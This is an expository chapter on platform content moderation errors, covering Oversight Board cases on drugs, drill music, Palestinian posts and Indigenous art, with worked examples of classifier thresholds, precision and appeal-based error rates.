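In 2022, a Facebook post asked for donations of drugs during a severe medicine shortage caused by Sri Lanka's financial crisis. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board Case of Sri Lanka Pharmaceuticals* (2023), Meta found that the post broke its drug rule but left it up. The Oversight Board upheld that decision in *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023). Here too, strict enforcement would have led to a worse result, and Meta had to know about the shortage to decide on an exception.

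### Three removals of a ketamine post

Unlike the earlier cases, the Oversight Board's *Promoting Ketamine for non-FDA approved treatments* (2023) ended with an order to remove a post. An Instagram user with about 200,000 followers had posted ten drawings about receiving ketamine for depression and anxiety. The caption described the experience as a "magical entry into another dimension". The post listed a ketamine provider as co-author and had a "paid partnership" label.

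Reviewers removed the post within half an hour of the first report and restored it on appeal less than five hours later. After a second report, they removed and restored it again in under half an hour. Several weeks later, after a third report, an automated system that relies on moderators' previous decisions removed the post. By then, reviewers had removed it twice and restored it twice. Meta's policy experts restored it about six months after the user posted it. The user was able to alert them to the removal partly because Meta gives extra support to some celebrities and businesses.

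Meta's rules allowed people to promote pharmaceutical drugs but not drugs that people take to get high, and ketamine can be either. The Oversight Board decided that a post about ketamine treatment should stay up only if it made clear that the treatment took place under medical supervision, which this post did not. A separate rule restricted paid promotion of drugs more tightly.

The reviewers could not see the "paid partnership" label or send the post to the team that enforces the rule on paid promotion. A classifier that received only the drawings and the caption would also lack the label. Meta could easily supply it in this case, and the Oversight Board recommended sending paid posts to reviewers or automated systems that can apply both sets of rules.

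### Drug sales that platforms missed

Platforms also leave up posts that do offer drugs for sale. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* describes tests with Instagram accounts that posed as teenagers. In December 2021, the accounts could find drugs for sale, including opioids and ecstasy, often in two clicks. The group repeated the test five months later and still found drugs easily. Techdirt's *Oversight Board Overturning Instagram Takedown Of Ayahuasca Post* points out that the ayahuasca ruling had come within a day of a widely discussed report on drug sales to teenagers on Instagram. Meta therefore faced criticism for removing too much and too little at the same time.

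Some of the missed material was paid advertising. Tech.co's *Investigation* reports that the Tech Transparency Project counted 452 ads for drugs on Meta's platforms in 15 weeks, 405 of them on Instagram. In the ketamine case, a pharmacy regulators' association told the Oversight Board that it had found several posts featuring ketamine, clearly marked as for recreational use, in less than a minute. Drug marketing was also publicly visible on social media in Thailand during 2025. Thaikla, Oo and colleagues (2026), who studied it in *Illicit drug marketing on social media in Thailand*, found posts partly through the platforms' own recommendations.

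Drug sellers are easy to find with these searches, but the searches cannot measure what share of sales posts the platforms miss. The 452 ads would be about 5% of the total if Meta had blocked another 9,000, and about half if it had blocked only 450.

When moderation misses a drug sale, the buyer can die. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Social Media and Illegal Drugs* attributes the sudden deaths of hundreds of children to fake pills containing fentanyl, a powerful opioid, that dealers sell on social media. The centre is a law firm for plaintiffs, so it has an interest in that claim, but the platforms also acknowledge the danger. Snapchat told CBS News that it warns young people about counterfeit pills containing fentanyl and uses machine learning to find and remove drug content.

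Since an overdose is much worse than a deleted post, a platform can reasonably have people check many harmless posts to find one seller. Deleting accounts without a check is harder to defend. In the earlier example of one dealer per 1,000 accounts, automatic deletion would remove about 29 innocent accounts for every dealer. Some of those might belong to people who use the platform to stay off drugs, and Bouzoubaa and colleagues note that people with addictions may have little support elsewhere. Human review would catch many errors, but two reviewers in a row misjudged the Adderall post.

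Meta could measure both kinds of error by checking random samples of the drug posts it removes and those it leaves up. In the Adderall case, the Oversight Board asked Meta to regularly assess how accurately reviewers judge drug posts. In the ketamine case, it asked for an audit of how Meta enforces its rules on selling and promoting drugs. Meta did not immediately commit to the audit, according to Gizmodo. In 2026, Meta announced plans to automate more of its drug enforcement.

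## Drill music and other posts read as threats

Drill is a style of rap in which performers describe street violence in the first person, often with specific local details. In Britain it is especially popular with young Black people. Listeners expect boasting, so it can be hard to tell which of the violence is real. The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) concerns a clip that Meta removed from Instagram as a threat after a request from London's Metropolitan Police. People made that decision, but software then applied it to other users' posts, and removals like these can become training data for classifiers.

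### A 21-second clip

In January 2022, an Instagram account with fewer than 1,000 followers posted part of the video for "Secrets Not Safe", by the rapper Chinx (OS), to announce the song's release. No user reported the post. The police emailed Meta asking it to review everything that contained the track, which they feared could lead to retaliation between gangs. They did not claim that the clip broke the law. Meta's specialist teams decided that the lyrics referred to a 2017 shooting and removed the clip as a veiled threat.

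Users cannot normally appeal the specialist teams' decisions, but a mistake at Meta sent this user's appeal to an ordinary reviewer, who found no violation and restored the clip. Ordinary reviewers don't see the background information the specialists have. Eight days later, after a second request from the police, Meta removed the clip again.

Meta's staff also removed 52 other posts containing the track. The company added the clip to a bank of banned material, and software that looks for copies removed another 112 posts by the end of August. One of the posts staff removed was on Chinx's own account. That removal took the account over the limit for permanent disabling. Meta deleted the account six months later, so the Oversight Board could not review that post.

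### The rule on veiled threats

Meta's internal guidance required two signals before a post could count as a veiled threat. One had to come from the post itself, such as a reference to past violence, and the other from its context, such as a local expert's confirmation that the post was potentially threatening. Meta's *Violence and incitement* now explains both publicly. A coded statement can be a threat signal if, for example, it implies knowledge of where someone lives. The context signal can be local expertise indicating that the statement could lead to imminent violence, a report from the target or their representative, or the fact that the target is a child.

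Under this rule, a photograph of Dana's house with the caption "Sleep well, Dana" would probably count as the threat signal. If Dana is an adult, the post counts as a veiled threat only if she reports it or someone with local knowledge confirms the danger. A classifier that receives only the post therefore cannot apply the whole rule. Ordinary reviewers cannot apply it either, because Meta reserves it for the specialist teams.

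### Why the Oversight Board restored the clip

The Oversight Board agreed that the lyrics referred to a shooting five years earlier, but it found the evidence of present danger too weak, given that boasts are conventional in drill. That evidence came from the police, who had also reported the track. Meta had no complaint from a target and no evidence that earlier lyrics had led to violence.

Meta had also misunderstood some of the words. The board's experts read "mash" as "gun" and "bun" as "shot", while Meta had read them as "cannabis" and "high". Meta therefore took a line about the gun used in a shooting to be about sharing a drug. Meta's specialists still judged the clip a threat, so they may have relied more on what the police told them than on the lyrics.

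The board added that the full track was still on streaming services and that it had seen no evidence of resulting violence. The second point is weak support, because even dangerous songs might not usually lead to attacks, and Meta could not have known the outcome when it decided. The board accepted that such decisions are urgent and that reasonable people might disagree about this one.

Meta created an additional route for appeals in 2023, according to its *Expanding User Appeals to the Oversight Board*. The board had also asked for figures on governments' requests to remove posts under Meta's own rules. In late 2025, Meta said it had completed that work, citing its reports for the European Union and Türkiye, but those reports would not include requests from the London police.

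### A bloodied portrait in Peru

Meta made the opposite mistake with a post whose meaning depended on both its picture and its caption. The Oversight Board's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* describes a portrait of a human rights leader altered, probably with AI, to show blood running down her face. The caption accused non-governmental organisations of financial wrongdoing and of encouraging violent protests. The person who posted it in July 2024 belonged to La Resistencia, a group known for intimidating and attacking activists and journalists.

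A reviewer left the post up. Meta later defended that decision, arguing that the woman looked unhurt, was smiling slightly, and had figurative "blood on her hands". The board unanimously found that the post contained a veiled threat. It replied to Meta that the woman was smiling because the original image was a professional portrait, and that her hands were not in the picture.

Nobody can say how often Meta makes either mistake, because the company does not count the posts it reviews for veiled threats. The board asked Meta to assess its accuracy every year. In *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025), Meta called this "challenging" but agreed to examine samples of posts that had reached its specialists. Those samples could reveal wrongful removals but would miss any threat that an ordinary reviewer had cleared, as a reviewer did at first in the Peru case.

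### What a classifier would learn from the removals

The Oversight Board used a freedom of information request to find out how often the police asked for music to be removed. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the police made 992 requests to social media and streaming companies, all about drill, and 879 led to removals. Meta received 28 of the requests, which led to 24 removals. These figures include corrections the police made in January 2023; the original decision gives totals of 286 requests and 255 removals.

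Later figures from the Metropolitan Police show that YouTube removed 315 of the 367 drill or rap videos that the force referred in the year to March 2023, 264 of the 292 referred the following year, and all 68 referred between April and December 2024.

A platform may remove a post because it defers to the police, so high removal rates do not prove that the police were right. The Metropolitan Police's written procedure states that the material is usually legal and that the platform decides whether to remove it. The force keeps a record when a platform removes an item but deletes the material when the platform refuses. An auditor therefore could not use the police records to study the videos that platforms refused to remove.

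Suppose a company trained a classifier on 992 drill songs that the police had referred and 10,000 songs from other genres. The company labelled the 879 drill songs that were removed as threats, and it labelled all the songs from other genres as harmless because the police had never mentioned them. A classifier that flagged every drill song and nothing else would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 89% and an F1 of 0.94 on this data. It would have learned to recognise drill rather than threats, so it would miss a threatening song in any other genre.

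Real training data would probably include drill that nobody had referred, so the shortcut would work less well. A classifier could still learn to treat drill slang as a sign of danger, much as the filters in the dialect audits reacted to words common in African American English. Copies would make this worse, because the original clip, the 52 posts that staff removed and the 112 that software removed would count as 165 examples of a threat, although they all followed from one judgement. Copies split between the training and test data could also inflate the classifier's score, as the duplicates in Harm-P probably did.

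The Oversight Board told Meta to remove the clip from the bank and restore the copies where possible. If Meta had used the copies for training, it would need to correct their labels too.

### Whether drill leads to violence

Cressida Dick, then head of the Metropolitan Police, argued that gangs use drill videos to taunt each other and announce what they will do to particular people, according to JOE's *YouTube deletes 30 music videos at request of Met Police*. *Knife Crime in the Capital* (2021), by the British think tank Policy Exchange, adds that social media give violence a much larger audience, so an attacker can gain more status and a victim can suffer more humiliation than when only bystanders saw the attack.

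Meta cited Policy Exchange's research when it defended the removal to the Oversight Board. According to The Independent's *One in three gangland murders in London linked to drill music*, the think tank linked drill to 36.5% of London's 41 gang-related homicides in 2018. It counted a case if the victim or perpetrator was an aspiring drill rapper, or if prosecutors used drill videos as evidence.

The Justice Gap's *Policy Exchange report linking drill music to violence ‘inaccurate’ and ‘misleading’* reports that 49 criminologists signed an open letter against the think tank's findings. In the Identities Journal Blog's *Missing the point* (2021), seven critics object that Policy Exchange had no evidence that rappers were more likely than others to commit crimes. They add that the lyrics prosecutors use often have no direct connection to the offence. Under Policy Exchange's method, a killing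 over a debt would count as linked to drill if the victim happened to rap. The critics accept that some acts of violence are connected to things said or done in a video, but not that the genre causes violence.

In *Violent music vs violence and music*, Kleinberg and McFarlane (2020) compared 549 London drill songs with police counts of homicide, robbery and violence with injury from December 2013 to November 2018. They used software to score how positive or negative the lyrics were. Almost a fifth of the words were missing from a list of 10,000 common English words, so they first translated 300 frequent slang terms by hand. The lyrics were negative throughout but became less so, while recorded violence rose overall. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between the two, and only one low point in the lyrics' scores, in January 2018, came shortly before a peak in homicides.

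This is some evidence against the idea that darker drill makes London more violent. But the researchers compared the trends by eye, and the crime counts included many offences unrelated to gangs. Word scores are also a crude measure of menace, since a gleeful taunt can contain many positive words. The study used only lyrics, and Kleinberg and McFarlane say they may have missed aggression in the pictures.

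The study also could not test Dick's narrower claim, because one video could provoke a stabbing without visibly changing the figures for a whole city. To test it, researchers would have to follow individual videos, check whether the people taunted in them are attacked, and compare the results with similar feuds in which nobody released a video.

### When a flag goes to the police

A flag that leads to an arrest should need stronger evidence than one that leads to removal, because a platform can restore a post but the police can't give back months in jail. Removal can still be a serious penalty, as it was for Chinx.

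Suppose a classifier's score is a reliable probability, p, that a post is a real threat. Let a be the harm that an intervention does if the post is harmless, and b the harm that it prevents if the threat is real. Intervening does more good than harm when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which means when

p > a / (a + b)

If a is 1 and b is 20, the threshold for removing a post is about 5%. If a police raid does ten times as much harm to an innocent person, a is 10 and the threshold rises to 33%. A raid may also prevent more harm than a removal does, because deleting a post does not take away anyone's weapons. If b is 40 for a raid, the threshold is 20%, still about four times the threshold for removal. A score of 0.10 could therefore justify a removal but not a raid.

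In 2014, New York police arrested 103 alleged gang members living in Harlem public housing, after monitoring their social media for four years. In seven conspiracy indictments of alleged Harlem gangs, nearly half of the evidence concerned social media. As far as is known, officers and prosecutors interpreted these posts without a classifier.

Jelani Henry, a young Black man from Harlem, spent 19 months in the Rikers Island jail after his arrest in 2012 for attempted murder. Prosecutors called him a gang member and pointed to photographs and to his "likes" on gang members' Facebook posts. Henry said the members were his friends and that he took no part in the gang's activities. The Nation's *How Social-Media Surveillance of Teenagers Led to a New Kind of Policing* reports that the case was dismissed because he had not had a speedy trial, so no jury decided what the likes meant. Likes are at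 least as ambiguous as the hand signs in the Chicago tweets, since people also like posts out of friendship or to avoid giving offence.

In August 2013, only about 1% of the 20,000 people in the New York police's gang database were white. If police misread posts by people in the database, most of the mistakes would therefore affect people who aren't white. The figure alone doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows the true membership of the city's gangs. Critics also point to Dylann Roof, a white man who had published a racist manifesto online but whom police had not identified as a threat before he killed nine people at a Black church in Charleston in 2015.

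In London, the police team that refers drill videos to platforms is part of a larger programme called Project Alpha. The Justice Gap's *New details revealed about Met scheme to ‘scour’ children’s social media* describes the programme as large-scale profiling that collects children's personal data. The police record each item that a platform removes, so their files can include posts that were removed by mistake.

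### Campus alerts about shooting stars

Social Sentinel, a service that hundreds of American colleges have used, scans social media for threats of violence and suicide and alerts campus officials, often the police. It analyses only text. Two former campus police chiefs launched it in 2015, and the company told customers that it scanned more than a billion posts a day.

The Dallas Morning News' *The Black Box* (2022) examined more than 4,200 posts that the service had flagged to four colleges between 2015 and 2019. None seemed to contain a serious, imminent threat. One mentioned a spear-fishing gun among the prizes at a fishing tournament, and another quoted a pop song about shooting stars. An official at North Carolina A&T estimated that 90% of its alerts were false positives. The police chief at the University of North Texas defended the service but said that 99.9% of its alerts needed no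 action.

The Pulitzer Center describes some officials' estimates as a "false positive rate" of close to 99%, but the figure is the estimated share of alerts that were false, which implies a precision of about 1%. If the service wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 harmless posts, a billion harmless posts a day would produce 10,000 false alerts.

By January 2019, the company was telling colleges that it flagged 90% fewer irrelevant posts. If 999 of every 1,000 alerts had been useless before, about 100 useless alerts would remain for each useful one, so 99% would still be wrong. People also stop reading alerts that are nearly always wrong. Kennesaw State University viewed only 34% of the alerts it received between April and September 2020. If real threats were spread evenly among the alerts, staff would have missed about two thirds of the threats.

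A former police chief at Florida State University credited the service with saving a student's life, but the reporters could not confirm any such case. The company's owner, Navigate360, called their findings inaccurate, speculative and significantly outdated. In Education Week's *Schools Are Deploying Massive Digital Surveillance Systems* (2019), co-founder Gary Margolis argued that the benefits of what the service catches far outweigh any harm from false positives. He gave the example of a student who threatened on Twitter to shoot a professor over an early exam. Police arrested the student, who said he meant no harm.

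The Dallas Morning News found that Kennesaw State's police had also used the service to follow demonstrators for days before a town hall meeting in 2017, although the company's chief executive said that it could not monitor protests.

A Social Sentinel alert led to jail for Robbie Robinson, a former Arizona State University football player. In early 2018, an athletics employee saw his angry tweets about the sport and passed them to the campus police, who entered his details into the system. It then flagged a tweet saying he had tried to buy a gun and "spray the stadium up". More than 60 officers surrounded the building where he was staying, but they never found a gun. Robinson spent nearly seven months in jail and pleaded guilty to disrupting an educational institution, a lesser felony than the original charge, and to possessing marijuana.

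Robinson told reporters that he had been describing past suicidal thoughts, and that the police misunderstood him partly because he is Black. Doctors later diagnosed a schizoaffective disorder. A careful reader of the tweet would still have wanted someone to check on him, so the alert was not the same kind of mistake as the one about shooting stars. Much of the harm came from the response to the alert. Margolis himself had told the US Senate in 2002 that police should work with mental health professionals in such cases, and that the ordinary criminal justice system could ruin the lives of mentally ill people who commit minor crimes.

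## Arabic posts and Indigenous art removed by Facebook

Outsiders rarely learn how Meta reached a decision about a post. Two organisations have had some access to this information: a consultancy that Meta hired to study its moderation in Israel and Palestine, and the Oversight Board, which can question the company about individual posts. They found mistakes by software and reviewers, as well as rules that harmed one group even when Meta applied them correctly.

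### The review of May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas. Civil society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech and leaving antisemitic posts up. The Oversight Board recommended an independent study of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned one from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a sustainable business consultancy, which published its conclusions in September 2022.

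BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected users, examined internal data on Arabic and Hebrew posts from Israel and Palestine, and reviewed individual removals and account restrictions. It published no error rates because it judged the data not good enough for formal disclosure. Meta had figures for the prevalence of violating posts only in whole markets, such as the Arabic-speaking one, and not in Israel or Palestine specifically. BSR therefore could not estimate how many posts Meta should have removed in each language. It could only identify posts that Meta had wrongly removed or wrongly left up, and it warns readers not to treat the review as an audit.

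### More wrongful removals in Arabic

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed some content and missed some violating content in both Arabic and Hebrew. Relative to the number of speakers in Israel and Palestine, Meta wrongly removed more content in Arabic. It left up more violating content in Hebrew, although BSR says that such misses are harder to measure.

Both differences shared a cause. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, and its software detected potential violations in Arabic at a significantly higher rate. Without a classifier to flag Hebrew posts, Hebrew speakers faced fewer false positives, but the people attacked in those posts had less protection. Because the Arabic classifier was built for one language, it presumably worked mainly on text.

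BSR also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because the dialect is less common and the training data came from the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood it. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. Hebrew is more uniform and most of its speakers live in Israel, so reviewers of Hebrew posts were likely to know the language and the local context.

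These two problems can reinforce each other, because posts that the classifier flags by mistake then go to reviewers who don't know the dialect either. BSR suggested that Meta investigate both as possible causes, but did not measure their effect. On the busiest days, Meta also had up to ten times the usual number of cases, and its staff told BSR that there were too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers to handle them.

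The per-user comparison does not show that a harmless Arabic post was more likely to be removed than a harmless Hebrew one. Suppose Meta wrongly removed 1% of harmless posts about the conflict in both languages, and Arabic speakers wrote three times as many such posts per person. They would have three times as many wrongful removals per user, even though the false positive rate was the same. BSR acknowledges that it had no data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. False positive rates probably did differ, given the missing classifier and the dialect problem, but nobody outside Meta can say by how much.

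Some of the damage came from a list of blocked hashtags rather than a classifier. An employee of an outside contractor added #AlAqsa to the blocklist after copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta's search results then stopped showing the hashtag, which Instagram and Facebook users had been using in posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

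A wrongful removal could also add a strike to the user's account, and enough strikes made the account harder to find or its posts less visible. Meta cancelled a strike when a user successfully appealed, but users who had not appealed kept theirs.

### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its reply, Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten, carry out parts of four, and study whether six were feasible. It declined to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. It also said that publishing its response was not an admission that BSR's findings were right. By then, Meta had launched a classifier for Hebrew and required its own staff to approve new blocked keywords.

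A year later, in September 2023, Meta (2023) marked as complete its work on the Hebrew classifier that BSR had recommended. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. That month, Meta acknowledged internally that it had not been using the classifier on Instagram comments, because it lacked the data to make the classifier work adequately, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The Intercept (2023).

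Meta took until November 2024 to launch a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. In its final update, Meta (2025) said it expected fewer errors as a result but gave no figures. BSR had also asked Meta to consider a classifier made for particular dialects. Meta responded with dialect-detection software, which helps with routing but does not make the hostile speech classifier better at Palestinian Arabic. Even in 2026, general models missed many of the hateful memes in tests on Arabic.

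By Meta's count, it has fully implemented 16 of the 21 recommendations, including four that it said it was already following before the review. It is still working on one, which is to publish how many posts governments ask it to remove under Meta's own rules. The Oversight Board wanted the same figures after the drill case. Meta has dropped the remaining four recommendations.

One of those would have had Meta measure the prevalence of hateful posts against particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. In 2021 the company could not tell BSR whether antisemitic content had increased during the fighting, because it did not record which group a hateful post attacked. Meta said in 2025 that it lacked the resources for this work and had other priorities. Without these figures, it cannot calculate recall separately for each targeted group. Civil society organisations had already called the company's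 follow-up insufficient in a letter reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024).

### A lower threshold for Palestinian comments

Hateful comments surged on Instagram after the attack of 7 October 2023, and Meta made its automatic filters stricter. The comments kept coming, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta tightened the filters again "but only there", according to the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). Muslim employees objected on an internal forum.

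According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, which cites that report, Meta's software normally had to be 80% confident that a comment was hostile before it acted. The company first lowered the threshold to 40% across the region, then to 25% for Palestinians.

A made-up example shows what the second step does. Suppose people in two places each write 10,000 comments, 200 of them hostile, and the classifier gives both sets these scores:

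| Score | Hostile comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 80 | 10 |
| 0.40 to 0.80 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | 30 | 70 |
| Below 0.25 | 30 | 9,670 |

The filter hides 140 hostile comments and 60 harmless ones at a threshold of 0.40, and 170 hostile comments and 130 harmless ones at 0.25. People in the place with the lower threshold have more than twice as many harmless comments hidden, even though the comments and the classifier are the same in both places. But readers there see only 30 hostile comments instead of 60.

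If a score is a reliable probability, a comment that scores between 0.25 and 0.40 has a 60% to 75% chance of being harmless. Most of the comments that Meta hid because of the second step would then have been harmless, regardless of the invented numbers.

Meta said it lowered the threshold because more of the comments from Palestinians broke its rules. That alone does not justify the change. If the scores are reliable, a place with more hostile comments already has more comments scoring above 0.40, and the filter hides them without a lower threshold.

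By the formula from the drill case, a threshold of 0.80 is justified only if wrongly hiding a comment is four times as bad as leaving a hostile one up. A threshold of 0.25 is justified only if leaving a hostile comment up is three times as bad as hiding a harmless one. Meta could defend the second ratio in a war, when a threat might lead to an attack, but it would need a reason to use a different ratio for Palestinians than for their neighbours.

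It could also defend the change by showing that the classifier's scores for Palestinian comments were too low. But BSR found extra wrongful removals in Arabic, which suggests that the scores were, if anything, too high. And if no classifier was scoring Hebrew comments on Instagram, no threshold could have made the filter stricter for them.

Meta confirmed a similar change to another classifier, which detects violent and graphic content. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, Meta lowered the classifier's threshold for posts from Israel and Gaza in every language and had not restored it by 11 December 2023. The company accepted that this would remove more harmless posts.

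The decision concerns a video from November 2023 that showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza. The caption condemned the attack. Software removed the video from Instagram. It also rejected the user's appeal, because the classifiers rated the video as very likely to break the rules. No person appears to have looked at the video until the Oversight Board took the case. Meta then restored it behind a warning screen.

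An appeal of this kind can't correct the classifier, because the classifier's own confidence decides the outcome. The caption could have helped, since Meta allows some graphic videos posted to raise awareness. But Meta's software did not appear to be set up to treat such a caption as a reason to add a warning screen instead of removing the video.

### Cases that users reported

In October 2023, Human Rights Watch asked social media users to send examples of wrongful removals and restrictions. It published the call in English, Arabic and Hebrew and invited cases from any political side. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports. Its researchers checked screenshots and other evidence, and excluded reports they could not verify or that might involve incitement. They kept 1,050 cases, of which 1,049 concerned peaceful support for Palestine and one concerned support for Israel.

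That ratio may partly reflect how often each group reported removals, so it does not show that Meta was 1,049 times as likely to remove a pro-Palestinian post by mistake. Suppose Meta had wrongly removed 2,000 pro-Palestinian posts and 500 pro-Israeli ones. If half of the users in the first group and one in 500 in the second had reported their cases, Human Rights Watch would have received 1,000 cases from the first group and one from the second. The real reporting rates are unknown, and the organisation warns that its cases may not reflect the overall distribution. The sample contains only apparent mistakes, so it cannot be used to work out a false positive rate or how many removals were correct. Most of the posts were in English, so the sample is weak evidence about the Arabic classifiers.

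The cases that Human Rights Watch describes are much better evidence of what kinds of mistake occurred than of how common they were. Several users reported that Instagram had cited its nudity rule to remove a photograph of a dead Palestinian man holding his dead daughter, although both were fully clothed. In hundreds of cases, Meta removed slogans such as "Ceasefire Now" as spam, or removed posts that mentioned Hamas neutrally. More than 300 users showed that they had been unable to appeal. Each type of restriction recurred at least 100 times, so these were not isolated accidents, but nobody can say what share of all posts they affected.

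A later study, Cristiano's *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (2026), analysed five years of cases that users had submitted to 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation. Novara Media's *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* reports that there were 3,520 cases and that, in the vast majority, Meta did not tell the user which rule they had allegedly broken. These cases are also self-selected, so they cannot be used to calculate error rates either. When it presented the study, 7amleh (2026) called for an independent audit of Meta's moderation relating to Palestine. The cases end in December 2025, before Meta announced that language models would take over much of its reviewers' work.

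### A wampum belt removed as hate speech

The Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision follows one captioned picture through every stage of review. In August 2021, an Indigenous artist in North America posted a photograph of a wampum belt on Facebook. Wampum belts record stories and agreements in patterns of woven shells. The artist's belt was about the residential schools to which Canada sent Indigenous children, often by force, and was inspired by the discovery of unmarked graves at a former school in Kamloops, British Columbia.

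The artist had titled the work "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man". The phrase comes from an American army officer who founded a boarding school meant to erase Indigenous culture. In the caption, the artist explained what each image on the belt meant, apologised for any pain the work might cause survivors, and said its sole purpose was to raise awareness.

One classifier gave the post a fairly low score for hate speech, and another predicted that many people would see it. Meta's system sent the post to a human reviewer because of the two results combined. This is a sensible way to set priorities, since a post with a 20% chance of being hateful and 50,000 likely viewers can do more harm than one with a 60% chance and 100 viewers. But it also means that art that reaches a large audience is more likely to be sent to a reviewer, who may misjudge it.

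The reviewer removed the post as hate speech the day after the artist published it. The post had over 4,000 views and more than 50 shares, and no user had reported it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer also called it hate speech. Meta restored the post later that month, after the Oversight Board had selected the case, but did not tell the artist until the end of September.

The software could not classify the post with confidence and sent it to human reviewers, as a moderation system should do with a doubtful post. Meta's rule also allowed people to quote hate speech to condemn it. The reviewers made the mistake, and Meta could not explain why, because reviewers do not record their reasons. Both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region and may have known little about residential schools. Meta argued that they did not need to, since the caption stated its purpose. Meta's guidance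 may have contributed to the mistake, because it required reviewers to remove hate speech when the user's intent was unclear and gave them little help in recognising quotations that condemn it.

The second reviewer did not know that the artist had contested the first decision, because Meta believed this information would bias the review. In 2018, Meta had tested telling reviewers that a post had already been reviewed and letting users add an explanation. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork* reports that only 2% of the information users provided supported reversing the decision. Most users disagreed with the rule or denied breaking it. A later test, in which users chose a reason from a menu and could then add their own words, gave more promising results. However, the artist's caption already contained the explanation, so a chance to add one during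 the appeal might not have changed the decision.

Nobody knows how common this mistake is. Meta told the Oversight Board that it had done no specific research on wrongful removals of art or of posts by Indigenous people. Its reviewers recorded whether a post broke the rules, but not whether it quoted hate speech to condemn it, and its software did not identify such posts either. To measure the error rate, Meta would first have to assemble a sample by hand. The board pointed out that a system with good average accuracy can still do badly on a small category like this one. Tests on hateful memes have also found that software often flags speech that objects to hate.

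### One cartoon and 215 appeals

In the second case, one wrong decision led to many removals. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a drawing a user posted in a Facebook comment in September 2020, during protests over a police killing. The drawing imitated the crest of Colombia's national police, but showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with words that translate as "Baton and Kick".

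The comment stayed up for 16 months. In January 2022, Facebook removed it because the cartoon in it matched one in a bank of images connected with criminal organisations. A reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake.

An image-matching system checks whether a picture is a copy of one that people have already judged, so unlike a classifier, it can't flag a new picture. It converts each image in a bank of judged images into a string of data called a hash, then looks for matches among the hashes of pictures that users post. It can check pictures as they are uploaded or search older posts, which explains how a comment from 2020 could disappear in 2022. Depending on the bank, Meta's system then deletes the post, puts a warning screen over it, or leaves it alone because reviewers have found the picture harmless. The same technology removed 112 copies of the drill clip.

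The two methods also fail differently. A classifier that wrongly flags one drawing of the police may clear a slightly different one. A matching system can recognise every copy of the cartoon correctly and still be wrong each time, because the cartoon should not have been in the bank. The system compares only pictures, so it treats a copy the same way whether the caption praises or condemns what it shows.

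The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal but cited a different rule, the one against incitement. Of the 215 people who appealed against removals of the cartoon, 210 won. Each successful appeal restored one copy but left the cartoon in the bank. The number of appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time this user's copy was removed, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case.

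These figures give a rough measure of how often reviewers err. The cartoon broke no rule, so reviewers were wrong to reject the other five appeals, an error rate of about 2.3%. The figures do not give the total number of removals, because many people never appeal. Meta told the board the total but did not allow it to publish the number.

For banks of this type, Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image is added. If each had a 2.3% chance of misjudging a harmless image, and their errors were independent, about one harmless image in 1,850 would be added to the bank. Two reviewers with the same training and guidance probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real error rate could be higher. A company that checks millions of images therefore needs a way to find wrong entries already in the bank.

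Appeals are a good signal that an image was banked by mistake, because almost everyone who appealed about the cartoon was right. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes a "circuit breaker" that stops acting on a banked image after a small number of successful appeals, so that people can review it again. Some of Meta's teams already used this feature, and the company expected more to adopt it. It would not help users whose posts had already been removed unless Meta also restored those posts, which it did with the cartoon only after the Oversight Board stepped in. Meta refused to publish its banks' error rates under each policy, arguing that the numbers would be misleading without the rest of its enforcement system.

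### When the rule itself is the problem

Better software and better-informed reviewers would have prevented the removal of the belt and the cartoon, but they would not have fixed another disadvantage that BSR found for Palestinians. Meta's policy on dangerous organisations banned praise of groups on its list, which draws on American terrorist designations and includes Hamas. Hamas also governed Gaza, but the policy had no exception for praising a listed group's work as a government. If someone in Gaza thanked local authorities who were part of Hamas for repairing a road, a reviewer who removed the post would have applied the rule correctly. The user would then have faced heavier penalties than for most other violations.

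BSR found no sign that Meta meant to harm Palestinians. It called the effect unintentional bias because the rule looks neutral but affects one population far more than others. A more accurate classifier would only have enforced the rule more often, as with the ban on praising drugs in the ayahuasca case.

In January 2024, Meta replaced its ban on "praise" with a narrower ban on "glorification". Meta (2024) also says it now allows more political discussion, on subjects such as elections and peace agreements, and removes some unclear references without a strike. The company published no before-and-after figures, so it is unknown whether these changes have reduced removals of political posts by Palestinians.

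Rules about nudity have had a similar effect on Indigenous people. In June 2025, the Oversight Board (2025) overturned Meta's decisions in three of four cases about images of bare-chested Indigenous women. It found that the nudity policy disproportionately affects people who share such images when the nudity is part of Indigenous beliefs and customs.

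## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models in 2026

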